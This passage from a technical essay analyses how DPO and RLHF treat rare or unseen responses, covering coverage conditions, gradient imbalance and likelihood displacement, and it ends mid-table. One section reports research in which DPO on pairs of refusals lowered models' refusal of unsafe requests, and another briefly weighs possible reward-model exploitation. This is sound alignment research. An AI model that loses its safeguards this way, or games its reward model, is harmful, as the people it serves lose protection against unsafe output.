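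The gap between J(π) and its maximum equals β · KL(π ‖ π*), so we can calculate how much is lost by missing C. Suppose training gets the ratio of A to B exactly right but leaves C at 0.1%. At β = 1, the model achieves 59% of the possible improvement in J over the starting model. At β = 0.5, it achieves only 22%. Poor sampling of C therefore does more damage at lower β, where the target gives C more probability.

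### How often C gets into the data

Suppose developers draw 1,000 pairs for this one prompt, taking both responses independently from the starting model.

| Pair | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the same response | 820 |
| A and B | 178 |
| A and C | 1.8 |
| B and C | 0.2 |

On average, C is compared with another response in about two pairs. The probability that C never appears in the 2,000 draws is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. For a 95% chance of seeing C at least once, the developers would need about 1,500 pairs.

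Nobody collects that many pairs for a single prompt. The LLM-jp-4 team drew four responses per prompt, which would give C a 0.4% chance of appearing. Keeping the best and worst of the four helps a little. A competent judge will always pick C if it is there, so the pair would contain C 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a single random pair. But for almost every prompt, the data would still not include the rare excellent response.

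A real dataset can contain rare *kinds* of response, spread over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has its own version of C and contributes one random pair, about 200 pairs will include a version of C. Those pairs are useful if the versions share something the model can learn, such as checking a calculation before answering, but much less useful if each version depends on an insight specific to its prompt.

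### The first DPO gradient

Even with unlimited data, C has little influence on the early steps of training. To see how little, take a model with one free parameter s(y) per response, where π_θ(y) is proportional to exp(s(y)). The normalising constant cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another, so the difference between two implicit rewards is

Δ = β [ (s(y) − s₀(y)) − (s(y′) − s₀(y′)) ],

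where s₀ denotes the starting values. For a single pair, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p(y ≻ y′), the predicted win probability minus the true one. A given response y comes first in the pair with probability μ(y) and second with the same probability, and both cases contribute equally. The push that gradient descent gives to its parameter is therefore

−∂L_DPO/∂s(y) = 2β μ(y) ( w_μ(y) − E_{y′∼μ}[σ(Δ)] ).

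At the start of training, every σ(Δ) equals one half, which leaves

−∂L_DPO/∂s(y) = 2β μ(y) ( w_μ(y) − ½ ).

The push is proportional to how often the response appears, times how far its average win probability exceeds one half.

| Response | μ(y) | w_μ(y) − ½ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.023 | −0.0210 |
| B | 0.099 | +0.208 | +0.0205 |
| C | 0.001 | +0.479 | +0.0005 |

C is far better than B, and its advantage over the average opponent is 2.3 times as large, but B appears 99 times as often. DPO therefore pushes B up about 43 times as hard as C.

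The probabilities change less unequally than the parameters do. As A's parameter falls, the freed probability is distributed among the other responses in proportion to their current probabilities, so C's log-probability initially rises about 46% as fast as B's. But 97% of C's rise comes from the change in the normalising constant, which would give an equally rare but terrible response the same increase.

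The imbalance affects how fast the model reaches the solution, but not the solution itself. B's updates shrink as it approaches its correct value, while C keeps rising slowly. With very small steps at β = 1, the gap between C and A takes nearly 300 times as many steps as the gap between B and A to get halfway to its correct value. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, so training can end while C is still far from its correct value.

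An optimiser such as Adam would reduce the imbalance in this small model, because it rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. It cannot reduce the imbalance as effectively in a language model, where the parameters that affect C's probability also affect the probabilities of many other responses.

C's total update is small because few pairs contain C, not because the updates within those pairs are small. In a comparison between C and A, the loss pushes C's parameter up exactly as hard as it pushes A's down. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities are inversely proportional to those probabilities, so the derivative for C is 900 times as large as the one for A.

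### Policy gradient starts with a similar bias

One might expect reinforcement learning on fresh samples to treat C better from the beginning, but it does not. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward by averaging over the model's own responses. In the model with one parameter per response, the exact result is

π_θ(y) ( r(y) − r̄ ),

where r̄ is the model's current average reward. The KL penalty adds nothing at the first step, because the divergence is at its minimum there.

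The starting model's average reward is 0.103. B gets a push of 0.099 × 0.897 ≈ 0.089, and C gets 0.001 × 3.897 ≈ 0.004, so B's push is about 23 times C's. This ratio is smaller than DPO's 43 only because rewards have no upper limit, while win probabilities cannot exceed 1. If we used the average win probability as the reward, the first step would point in the same direction as DPO's.

The two methods start to differ once the model has changed. Suppose that, at β = 0.5, training has brought the model to 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. Policy gradient with the KL penalty pushes C up about 6.5 times as hard as B. From the same point, DPO on pairs from the original model pushes B about 230 times as hard as C, because its data have not changed.

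Multiplying each old sample by an importance weight, π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), corrects for this change. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses these weights to write the policy gradient as an average over responses from the starting model. All the weights equal 1 at the first step, but once C's probability has risen from 0.1% to 20%, its weight is 200. The ordinary DPO loss does not include these weights. The correction gives an unbiased estimate if the responses are independent draws from the starting model, but not if developers select informative pairs from a larger pool.

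Fresh samples come from the current model, so if the model moves away from C, the samples do too. In a toy experiment in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), a model chose among 1,000 options, and the best one was in a region it rarely sampled. DPO with fresh samples drew 64 options at each of 5,000 iterations, but it never drew the best one and settled on a worse option. Versions with an exploration bonus found the best option.

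*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the objective itself. Because the push includes the factor π_θ(y), the more common of two equally good responses gets the larger push, and its lead in probability grows. To correct this, the paper divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. If we hold that divisor fixed while taking the gradient, the first push becomes r(y) minus π_θ(y) times the sum of all the rewards. This push is about eight times as large for C as for B.

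That is only an average, however. C still appears about once in a thousand draws, and when it does, its scaled reward is 4,000. Dividing by the probability removes the bias against C but makes the outcome depend heavily on whether C is drawn.

### Few comparisons can also give a rare response too much weight

Rarity can also cause the opposite error. Suppose C appears in two pairs and wins both, which happens about 96% of the time if both opponents are A. No finite reward fits this record, as is true for any response that never loses.

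A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows both sides of this. They assume that the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The DPO solution is then

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_w(y)/π_l(y) )^(1/β).

With plenty of data, the rarity of C cancels out of the ratio, because C is rare among both the winners and the losers. With two wins and no losses, the ratio is infinite. (In ordinary preference data the winner and loser are not independent, so the formula is approximate. For A, B and C it puts the factor by which the odds of C against A should grow at about 50, when the correct figure at β = 1 is about 55.)

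The 178 comparisons between B and A are enough to estimate their reward gap well, since the standard error is about 0.17 and the true gap is 1. C has only two comparisons with A, so the estimated gap can only be plus infinity, zero or minus infinity, when the true gap is 4. To estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.5, we would need about 226 comparisons between C and A, which would take roughly 126,000 random pairs for this one prompt.

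Two wins don't prove that a response is good. A mediocre response that wins half its comparisons has a 25% chance of winning two in a row, and one that wins only 22% still has about a 5% chance. A large dataset contains many rare responses, so some bad ones will win every comparison they appear in.

The few pairs with C have little influence early in training, so a short run gives C too little weight. A long run, especially one with many passes over the same data, keeps raising C's implicit reward past the correct value. It does the same for any mediocre response with two lucky wins. Stopping early limits the damage from lucky wins, but it also leaves C with too little weight.

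A reward model can make a similar mistake when its scores depend partly on an irrelevant feature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, which the starting model produces with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare response gets the highest score even though it is the least acceptable.

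The cause here is a wrong reward model, and drawing more samples would not correct it unless they led someone to correct the scores. The error is hard to notice because the affected responses are rare. The correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88 over the starting model's own output, so the reward model looks reliable.

The rare response, C, overtakes the best alternative in the target distribution only if β falls below about 0.006, because its lead in reward is tiny and its starting probability is low. The KL penalty that holds C back is useful here because it also holds back responses that a faulty judge mistakes for C.

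### Sampling better responses more often

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied whether more frequent good responses would strengthen the DPO gradient. Their first result has the same form as the calculation above. After one small step, the change in a response's implicit reward is proportional to the product of three quantities:

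- how often the response appears in the data
- its true win probability minus the one that the model predicts
- the square of the derivative of its implicit reward with respect to the model's parameters.

The labels have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the proof treats each response as if it moved independently of the others.

Real language models do not satisfy that second assumption. Kim and colleagues tested it on 64 prompts with responses from GPT-4o. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and an unrelated response hardly changed. A paraphrase of the preferred response also became more likely. When Kim and colleagues instead took one step on all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely, which the formula does not predict. They attribute this partly to interference between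 pairs with related meanings.

Such spillover can raise the probability of a rare response C that resembles a common good response, even if C never appears in the data. It may also lower C's probability if C resembles a common bad response, even when C wins its own comparisons.

To avoid this complication, Kim and colleagues switched to a much simpler model in which each response is a single number, given by a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise. The reward is minus the squared distance from the right answer. They compared ordinary sampling, which draws both responses at random, with *best-of-K* sampling, where the first response is the best of K random draws and the second is a single random draw.

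Applied to our example, best-of-16 sampling would raise the chance that the first response is C from 0.1% to 1.6%.

In the Gaussian model, the upper bound on the gradient's size is proportional to the average distance between the two responses, measured in standard deviations of the noise. When the model's typical output is far from the right answer, the best of K draws tends to lie well towards that answer, which increases the distance between the responses. The curvature of the loss also increases, which generally makes optimisation easier.

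If the typical output is already about right, the result reverses. The best draw lies near the centre, so the two responses are closer together on average than two random draws. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gradient bound still improves, but they use a value of 1/√π ≈ 0.56 for random sampling. Two independent standard normal draws differ by 2/√π ≈ 1.13 on average. With that figure, both the bound and the curvature fall. The theory therefore supports best-of-K sampling for a model that is far from the right answer, though even there a higher upper bound does not guarantee a larger gradient.

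In simulations that started from a perturbed copy of the correct 32-dimensional model, best-of-8 sampling approached the correct parameters faster than random sampling and ended with a smaller error, which is consistent with the favourable case.

Kim and colleagues then tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the model, scored them and the original response with a reward model, and used the highest-scoring one as the new preferred response. They trained one model on the original pairs and another on the new pairs. In a second round, they sampled from the model trained on the new pairs and trained it again.

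Two models were compared by drawing eight responses per prompt from each and checking which model's best response scored higher on the same reward model.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| One round of improvement vs original pairs | 52.7% |
| Two rounds vs one round | 52.1% |
| Two rounds vs original pairs | 58.6% |

Extra training alone does not explain the gains. Kim and colleagues also trained models on the original data while updating the reference model between rounds. The models with improved data beat these models 52.4% of the time after one round and 54.1% after two.

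After two rounds, however, accuracy on the maths test GSM8K fell from 80.5% to 77.0%, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 76.2% to 68.6%. Kim and colleagues see no consistent sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. That is a generous reading of IFEval's drop of more than seven points, given that they used the same reward model to choose the training responses and judge the results.

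The experiment also changed several things at once. The new preferred responses scored higher and came from the model itself instead of from UltraFeedback's pool of other models. The results fit the theory that frequent good responses strengthen the gradient, but they do not isolate the effect of frequency.

### What fine-tuning on the winners can achieve

A method simpler than DPO shows how much rarity can limit improvement, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In this method, developers fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred response in each pair. Zhang and Ranganath derived the fine-tuned model's exact win rate against the starting model, assuming that both responses in each pair were sampled independently from the starting model.

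For a given prompt, a response's share of the winners is proportional to how often it appears times how often it wins:

π_SFT(y) = 2 π_ref(y) w(y),

where w(y) is its average win probability against the starting model. The factor of 2 is there because the average of w over the starting model's responses is one half. To get the new model's win rate, we average w over its responses:

win rate = 2 E_{y∼π_ref}[ w(y)² ] = ½ + 2 Var_{y∼π_ref}( w(y) ).

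With many prompts, the variance is averaged over them. The model gains more when the starting model's responses differ more in quality, and it gains nothing when they are all equally good, because the variance is then zero.

Suppose the starting model gives one response 1% of the time, and that response wins 90% of the time on average. If all the other responses are alike, each wins about 49.6% of the time. The variance of the win rates is then about 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016, and the fine-tuned model beats the starting model only about 50.3% of the time. It gives the highly preferred response 1.8% of the time instead of 1%.

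This method can at most double a response's probability, because w(y) cannot exceed 1. C's probability would rise from 0.1% to just under 0.2%, and the win rate for A, B and C together would be 51.0%. About 86% of that gain comes from B and less than 5% from C. The reward-based target would win 55.0% of the time at β = 1 and 83.8% at β = 0.5, so the weakness comes mostly from fine-tuning on winners. DPO can more than double a response's probability, although its first step also weights each response by how often it appears.

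When Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the preferred responses from a public dialogue dataset, the measured win rate was consistent with the formula's prediction.

They also proved a more general version for other ways of filtering the data. In this version, the win rate exceeds one half by the covariance between a response's chance of passing the filter and its average win probability, divided by the average chance of passing. A filter that keeps only the 1%-likely response in the example would raise the win rate from 50.3% to 90%, but it would discard 99 of every 100 responses, and the developers would need some way to recognise the response to keep.

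## What happens to responses the dataset does not cover

For almost every prompt, the excellent but rare response C is missing from the data, along with nearly everything else the model could have written. Training still changes the probabilities of these missing responses, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the same parameters determine all of them.

### Two definitions of coverage

Song and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage RLHF in terms of *coverage*, which limits how much more likely a response can be under a model than under the sampling distribution μ. They take μ = π_ref throughout.

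*Global coverage* holds with constant K_glo if, for every model π and every response y,

π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ K_glo.

This condition must hold for every model, including one that always answers y, so it amounts to requiring π_ref(y) ≥ 1/K_glo for every response y. For A, B and C, the constant is 1,000, because the starting model gives C once in a thousand draws. The constant can't be smaller than the number of possible responses, since N probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all exceed 1/N. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so a real language model would need a constant of at least 10^500 to have global coverage.

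*Local coverage* requires the same bound only for models near the starting model. If KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε, every ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) must be at most a constant K_ε. In the example with A, B and C, a model within ε = 1 can give C at most about 22% of the time, so K_ε is about 221. Once ε reaches log 1000 ≈ 6.9, the allowed region includes the model that always answers C, and the two constants are equal.

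Local coverage is a weaker requirement on the starting model, but the difference can be small. The KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the ratio, so it can stay low even when the ratio is enormous on very improbable responses. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 100-token response probability 0.1, so the whole response has probability 10^−100. A model within ε = 1 can still give that response about 0.45% of the time, a ratio of 4.5 × 10^97. Song and colleagues acknowledge that K_ε can be exponentially large and simply assume it is reasonably small.

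When the starting model gives some response a probability of exactly zero, global coverage fails. Local coverage can still hold, because any model at a finite KL distance from the starting model must also give that response zero probability.

### A perfect fit with probability in the wrong place

Song and colleagues use this case to show that DPO needs global coverage. The starting model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and it never gives response U. A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 1. At β = 1, the target distribution is 76.8% A, 23.2% B and no U.

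They then assume a closer fit than DPO's loss can guarantee, in which the implicit reward plus the constant β log Z matches the true reward of the sampled responses with a small average squared error, at most δ. If a model's implicit reward is too low by √δ for both A and B, the probability of each is its target times exp(−√δ/β), and the remainder goes to U. With √δ = 0.1 and β = 1, A has a probability of 69.5%, B 21.0% and U 9.5%. With the same error and β = 0.1, U has a probability of 63%.

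Since π_ref(U) = 0, the KL divergence from the starting model is infinite, so the objective J is minus infinity whether U is a good or bad response.

The real DPO loss constrains the model even less, because an equal error in both implicit rewards cancels. A model that gives 7.7% to A, 2.3% to B and 90% to U has the same loss as the target.

IPO fails in the same way. If B beats A 73% of the time and β = 0.5, IPO's squared loss is smallest when the odds of B against A have grown by a factor of about 1.6. Any model with those odds minimises the loss, regardless of how much probability it gives to U.

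DPO has this problem even with a softmax model, which gives every response a nonzero probability. Suppose the starting model gives U, whose true reward is 0, a probability of one in a million. The model with 9.5% on U then scores J ≈ −0.86, compared with 0.10 for the starting model and 0.16 for the target. Its average squared error rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101, because the average is over the starting model's responses, which almost never include U.

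Song and colleagues prove that the loss permits such a model, which is weaker than showing that training finds it. If A, B and U each had a separate parameter, gradient descent on comparisons of A with B would raise U's probability only from 1 in a million to about 1.4 in a million. For U's probability to rise much, the parameters that separate A from B must also affect U.

### The error bounds and the role of bounded rewards

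Both of the paper's guarantees start from the same inequality. Let r̂ be the learned reward, implicit or explicit, and let π̂ be the model that maximises J with r̂ in place of r. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_{y∼π*, y′∼π̂}[ (r(y) − r̂(y)) − (r(y′) − r̂(y′)) ].

The shortfall is at most the reward error on the target's responses minus the reward error on the learned model's responses. Preference data control the error only on responses from π_ref. Moving from π_ref to either of the other distributions multiplies a response's weight by at most K, so moving both responses of a pair multiplies the average squared error by at most K², and its square root by K. This gives, up to a constant factor,

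- for DPO: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ K_glo · √δ
- for two-stage RLHF: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ K_ε · √δ, with ε = 2R′/β.

If the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the RLHF model stays within a KL distance of 2R′/β from the starting model, and local coverage is enough. DPO has no such limit, as U shows.

The bounds separate the methods in principle but give little indication of how much they differ. In the example with A, B and C at β = 1, the bound with K_glo = 1,000 and a typical error of 0.1 allows a shortfall of about 100, although the starting model is only 0.10 short of the target. The RLHF bound is no tighter there, because the rewards go up to 4, so ε = 8, and every distribution over the three responses lies within that distance. The bounds also assume a small reward error, but the misspecified model of Gopalan and colleagues shows that DPO's reward error may not be small even when coverage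 is good.

The separation depends on R′. In the earlier case, where the starting model gives U one chance in a million, a reward model trained on A and B might assign U a reward of 20 when its true reward is 0. This mistake adds only 0.0004 to the average squared error. But at β = 1, U's weight in the RLHF solution becomes 10^−6 × e^20 ≈ 485, compared with 1.17 for A and B together, so the "online" model produces U 99.8% of the time. With learned rewards capped at 4, it would produce U about 0.005% of the time.

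Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails on their own example without the cap. They argue that an unbounded reward is unrealistic, because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, while nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward. This is a fair description of practice. RLHF's advantage here comes from the cap and a KL penalty measured on the model's own responses, not from any new information about U, which no judge has compared with another response. DPO can add the KL penalty too, as the hybrid method HyPO does. The cap would also have prevented the reward model from giving U a reward of 20 if U had deserved it.

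In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) claim that online methods need the data to cover only the optimal model, and that they succeed because they explore regions the data left out. The theorem establishes neither claim. Song and colleagues in fact conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot succeed with coverage of the optimal model alone, because a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios.

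### Covering only the target

Coverage of the optimal model alone is enough for *pessimistic* methods. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits a learned model's shortfall into the reward error on the responses of the model it is compared with and the reward error on its own responses. The error on its own responses is more dangerous, because training makes the learned model more likely to produce responses whose reward is overestimated. A pessimistic method scores each response near the lowest reward consistent with the data, so U, which has no data, gets a low score.

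*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for learning from preferences. The leading term of its error bound grows with √(K(π*)/n), where n is the number of comparisons and K(π*) measures coverage of only the optimal policy. Exact pessimism is hard to compute, and Song and colleagues dismiss an earlier preference-based algorithm as intractable for language models. Practical versions of pessimism, such as chi-squared regularisation, add a penalty to the loss instead.

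In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) reach a similar-looking conclusion for ordinary offline losses, including those of DPO and IPO. They assume that a single model π* in the available class fits the preferences on every pair as well as possible. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, π* is the target distribution, whatever μ is. It is then enough for the data to cover π*, meaning that π*(y)/μ(y) never exceeds some constant K.

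In the example with A, B and C, this constant is about 45 at β = 1 and 646 at β = 0.5, compared with 1,000 for global coverage. A developer who can choose μ should therefore make sure it covers the responses the target would produce, but it need not cover every conceivable answer. This principle is useful, although the developer does not know the target in advance.

This result is compatible with the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because the two results measure failure differently. Agarwal and colleagues bound KL(π* ‖ π_θ), which averages over the target's responses. For the model that puts 9.5% on U, this divergence is only 0.1, but its J is minus infinity because J includes an average over the model's own responses.

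Even so, the model that puts 90% of its probability on U has a divergence of 2.3 and a perfect DPO loss, so some assumption must exclude it. A limit on the log-probabilities does this by requiring every model in the class, including π*, to give every response at least some minimum probability. If μ has to cover π*, then μ cannot give any response zero probability either. Unless responses share features, this brings back a form of global coverage.

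### Whether DPO can raise a good response it has never seen

Pan and colleagues prove that if a good response cannot appear in the data, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. They conclude that DPO has no mechanism for making such a response more likely. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes an unseen response the most probable one.

The proof by Pan and colleagues treats the log-ratio log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) as a separate variable for each response. A response missing from the dataset has no term in the loss, so the derivative with respect to its log-ratio is zero and training leaves it unchanged. But in a real model, these log-ratios cannot be adjusted separately.

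One reason the probability of an unseen response can change is that the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose responses A, B and C have a parameter each, and DPO trains only on comparisons of A with B at β = 1. As A loses probability, C rises from 0.1% to 0.14%, regardless of C's quality. The theorem is therefore not literally true of probabilities, but a weaker version holds. Without shared parameters, DPO cannot favour a good unseen response over a bad one.

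The other reason is that responses do share parameters. A small gradient step of size η on one pair changes the log-probability of any response y by about

ηβ · σ( r̂_θ(y_l) − r̂_θ(y_w) ) · ⟨ ∇log π_θ(y), ∇log π_θ(y_w) − ∇log π_θ(y_l) ⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions. So y becomes more probable if the parameter changes that raise its probability are more similar to those that raise the winner's than to those that raise the loser's. The formula is the same whether or not y appears in the data.

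In the example by Song and colleagues, two numerical features describe each response, and both the reward and the model's log-probabilities are linear in those features. The reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second. (The paper gives the weights as 10 and 1, which would make y₁ the best response, but the result it describes requires the order used here.) The preference data contain only comparisons between y₁ and y₂.

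| Response | Features | In the data | Reward | Before DPO | After DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | Yes | 5.5 | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | No | 10 | 33.3% | 98.9% |

The comparisons show a reward gap of 4.5 between y₁ and y₂. Because y₂ lies halfway between y₁ and y₃, a linear reward must put y₃ another 4.5 above y₂. DPO therefore lowers the probability of the two responses in the data and raises that of the unseen y₃, which is the best response. The probabilities move in these directions at every β.

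The ratio definition of coverage fails for y₃, whose probability under μ is zero, but a definition based on features still works. If φ(y) denotes a response's features and Σ the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the data, then φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y) measures how far y lies outside the directions that the data explore. When y₁ and y₂ are equally common, this quantity is 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃. The value for y₃ is higher but finite, and extrapolating to y₃ increases the error only modestly. An error of 0.1 in the gap between y₁ and y₂ becomes 0.2 in the gap between y₁ and y₃.

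A larger simulation, with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, gave the same result. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less probable.

The extrapolation relies on the assumption that the reward follows the features. If y₃ actually had a reward of −10, the comparisons between y₁ and y₂ would be the same, and DPO would still give y₃ 98.9%. Which paper's conclusion holds therefore depends on whether responses share parameters, the data vary along the features that matter, and the true reward depends on those features in the way the model assumes. Language models clearly meet the first condition, but we cannot tell from the data whether they meet the other two for a particular unseen response.

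Song and colleagues simulated DPO with 500 responses, half of them absent from the data. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the absent responses, although it had no evidence about their quality. The direction of this change depends on the details of training. Plain gradient descent from a uniform softmax model would lower the average, because the preferred responses gain more probability than the rejected ones lose.

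### Writing the missing response into the data

Developers who know what a good answer looks like don't have to rely on extrapolation. They can have a person or a stronger model write one and use it as the preferred response. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of this in which the preferred responses come from a fixed outside source and the rejected responses are newly sampled from the current model.

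When the two implicit rewards are close, the factor σ(r̂_θ(y_l) − r̂_θ(y_w)) in the DPO gradient is about one half. The gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over the model's own responses, so if the rejected responses come from the model, they contribute almost nothing. This leaves β/2 times the gradient for fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a small KL term. DPO is then nearly supervised fine-tuning, and it can teach the model little that the preferred responses do not contain.

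Their formula for the fixed-data solution, which multiplies π_ref by (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), supports the same conclusion. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, π_l cancels π_ref, and the solution is π_w, the distribution of preferred responses. For a response that is neither preferred nor rejected in the dataset, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The formula is undefined there, so the response's probability after training depends on the parametrisation and the optimiser.

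The fine-tuning result holds only when β times the difference in log-ratios stays small. A small β alone does not ensure this, because the difference can grow very large in long DPO runs.

### Why both responses in a pair become less probable

In the feature example, the winner lost probability along with the loser. This is common in real DPO training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says a core issue with DPO is that training only widens the gap between the two responses.

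Whether a drop in a preferred response's probability is a fault depends on where that probability goes. At β = 0.25, the exact target for A, B and C gives 99.9% of the probability to C. B's share drops from 9.9% to 0.06%, even though B wins most of its comparisons. If the data consisted mainly of comparisons between A and B, a perfectly trained model would therefore make nearly every response in its dataset less probable.

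Agarwal and colleagues tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries in a 770-million-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Under DPO's logistic loss, both fell sharply towards zero, with the rejected summaries falling faster. Under IPO's squared loss, both fell only slightly.

By the end of training, the average difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios had reached about 73 with DPO and 4.7 with IPO. At the β of 0.1 used for DPO, a difference of 73 corresponds to a predicted win probability of 99.93%. The loss is almost flat there, so it barely constrains the model. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues divides by the curvature of the loss, which for DPO shrinks exponentially as the difference grows. Its guarantee for DPO is therefore nearly worthless at the difference reached in training.

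A winner's probability can fall after training on its own pair only if responses share parameters. If each response had its own parameter, a step on a single pair would raise the winner's parameter by some amount g and lower the loser's by g. The winner's log-probability would then change by about g(1 − π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)), which is always positive, so competition for probability cannot by itself cause the fall.

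Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, explain this fall in the preferred responses' log-probability, which they call *likelihood displacement*. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding h, and stores another vector W_z for each token z. The larger the inner product of h and W_z, the more probable the token. If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, DPO moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, which includes most of the words' meaning.

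In a simplified picture, the tokens "Never", "No" and "Yes" lie on a line in that order from left to right, and training moves only h. The direction from "Never" to "No" then points towards "Yes". Each token's log-probability changes in proportion to its position minus the average position, which here is −0.85.

| Token | Position | Starting probability | Relative change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
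| Yes | +1 | 10% | +1.85 |
| No (preferred) | −1 | 85% | −0.15 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 5% | −1.15 |

Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but the probability moves to "Yes". DPO is extrapolating as it did with y₁, y₂ and y₃, continuing past the preferred response in the direction away from the rejected one. That direction led to the best response in Song and colleagues' example, but here it leads to the opposite of the intended answer.

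Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They used DPO to train each model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; forms of "Yes" |
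| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

The large change in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. The changes in the other rows are partly harmful. Training on a single prompt with one-token answers rules out explanations that depend on interference between training examples or on long responses. IPO produced similar results, so the logistic loss is not the only cause.

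For longer responses, the theory leads to a score for how strongly a pair should push its own winner down. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two responses. The *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, is

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback with different CHES scores. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more for subsets with higher scores, and rose for those with the lowest. Edit distance, the amount of text that must change to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls.

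They then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. For each unsafe prompt, they drew two responses from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on this data cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Choosing between the two refusals at random made little difference, so the reward model's preferences do not explain the drop.

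This fits poorly with Raheja and Pochhi's view that likelihood displacement comes from the limits of offline data. The dataset was fixed, but its responses came from the starting model, as theory usually recommends. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models did not cause displacement. A model that nearly always refuses produces pairs of nearly identical refusals, and such pairs tend to have high CHES scores. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores also prevented the drop in refusals. The starting model's responses were therefore usable, as long as the two responses in each pair differed enough.

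## Why a lower loss on old samples need not mean a better model

When Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of refusals, the models learned to prefer some refusals to others but then refused unsafe requests less often. The DPO loss can fall while refusals become rarer because the loss is averaged over the fixed distribution μ, whereas the refusal rate is averaged over π_θ, which changes with every update.

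### Where the two averages part

Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the starting model, so that μ = π_ref. Let W be the trained model's win rate against the starting model, which is the average of w_μ(y) over the trained model's own responses. As the comparison with policy gradient implied, DPO's first step points in the same direction as the gradient of W. With unlimited data, the exact relation at that step is

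−∇L_DPO = 2β ∇W.

A small enough first step therefore lowers the loss and raises the win rate together, even if the responses share parameters.

This equality holds only at the starting point. Afterwards, the DPO gradient still weights each response by μ(y), whereas the gradient of W weights it by π_θ(y).

The damage can be severe even when the data cover every response and the labels are perfect. For example, suppose a good response G, a fair one F and a terrible one T have rewards of 1, 0 and −5. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and β = 1. Another model could have exactly the right ratio of G to F but give T half of the probability.

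| Model | G | F | T | DPO loss | Win rate against starting model | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0.50 |
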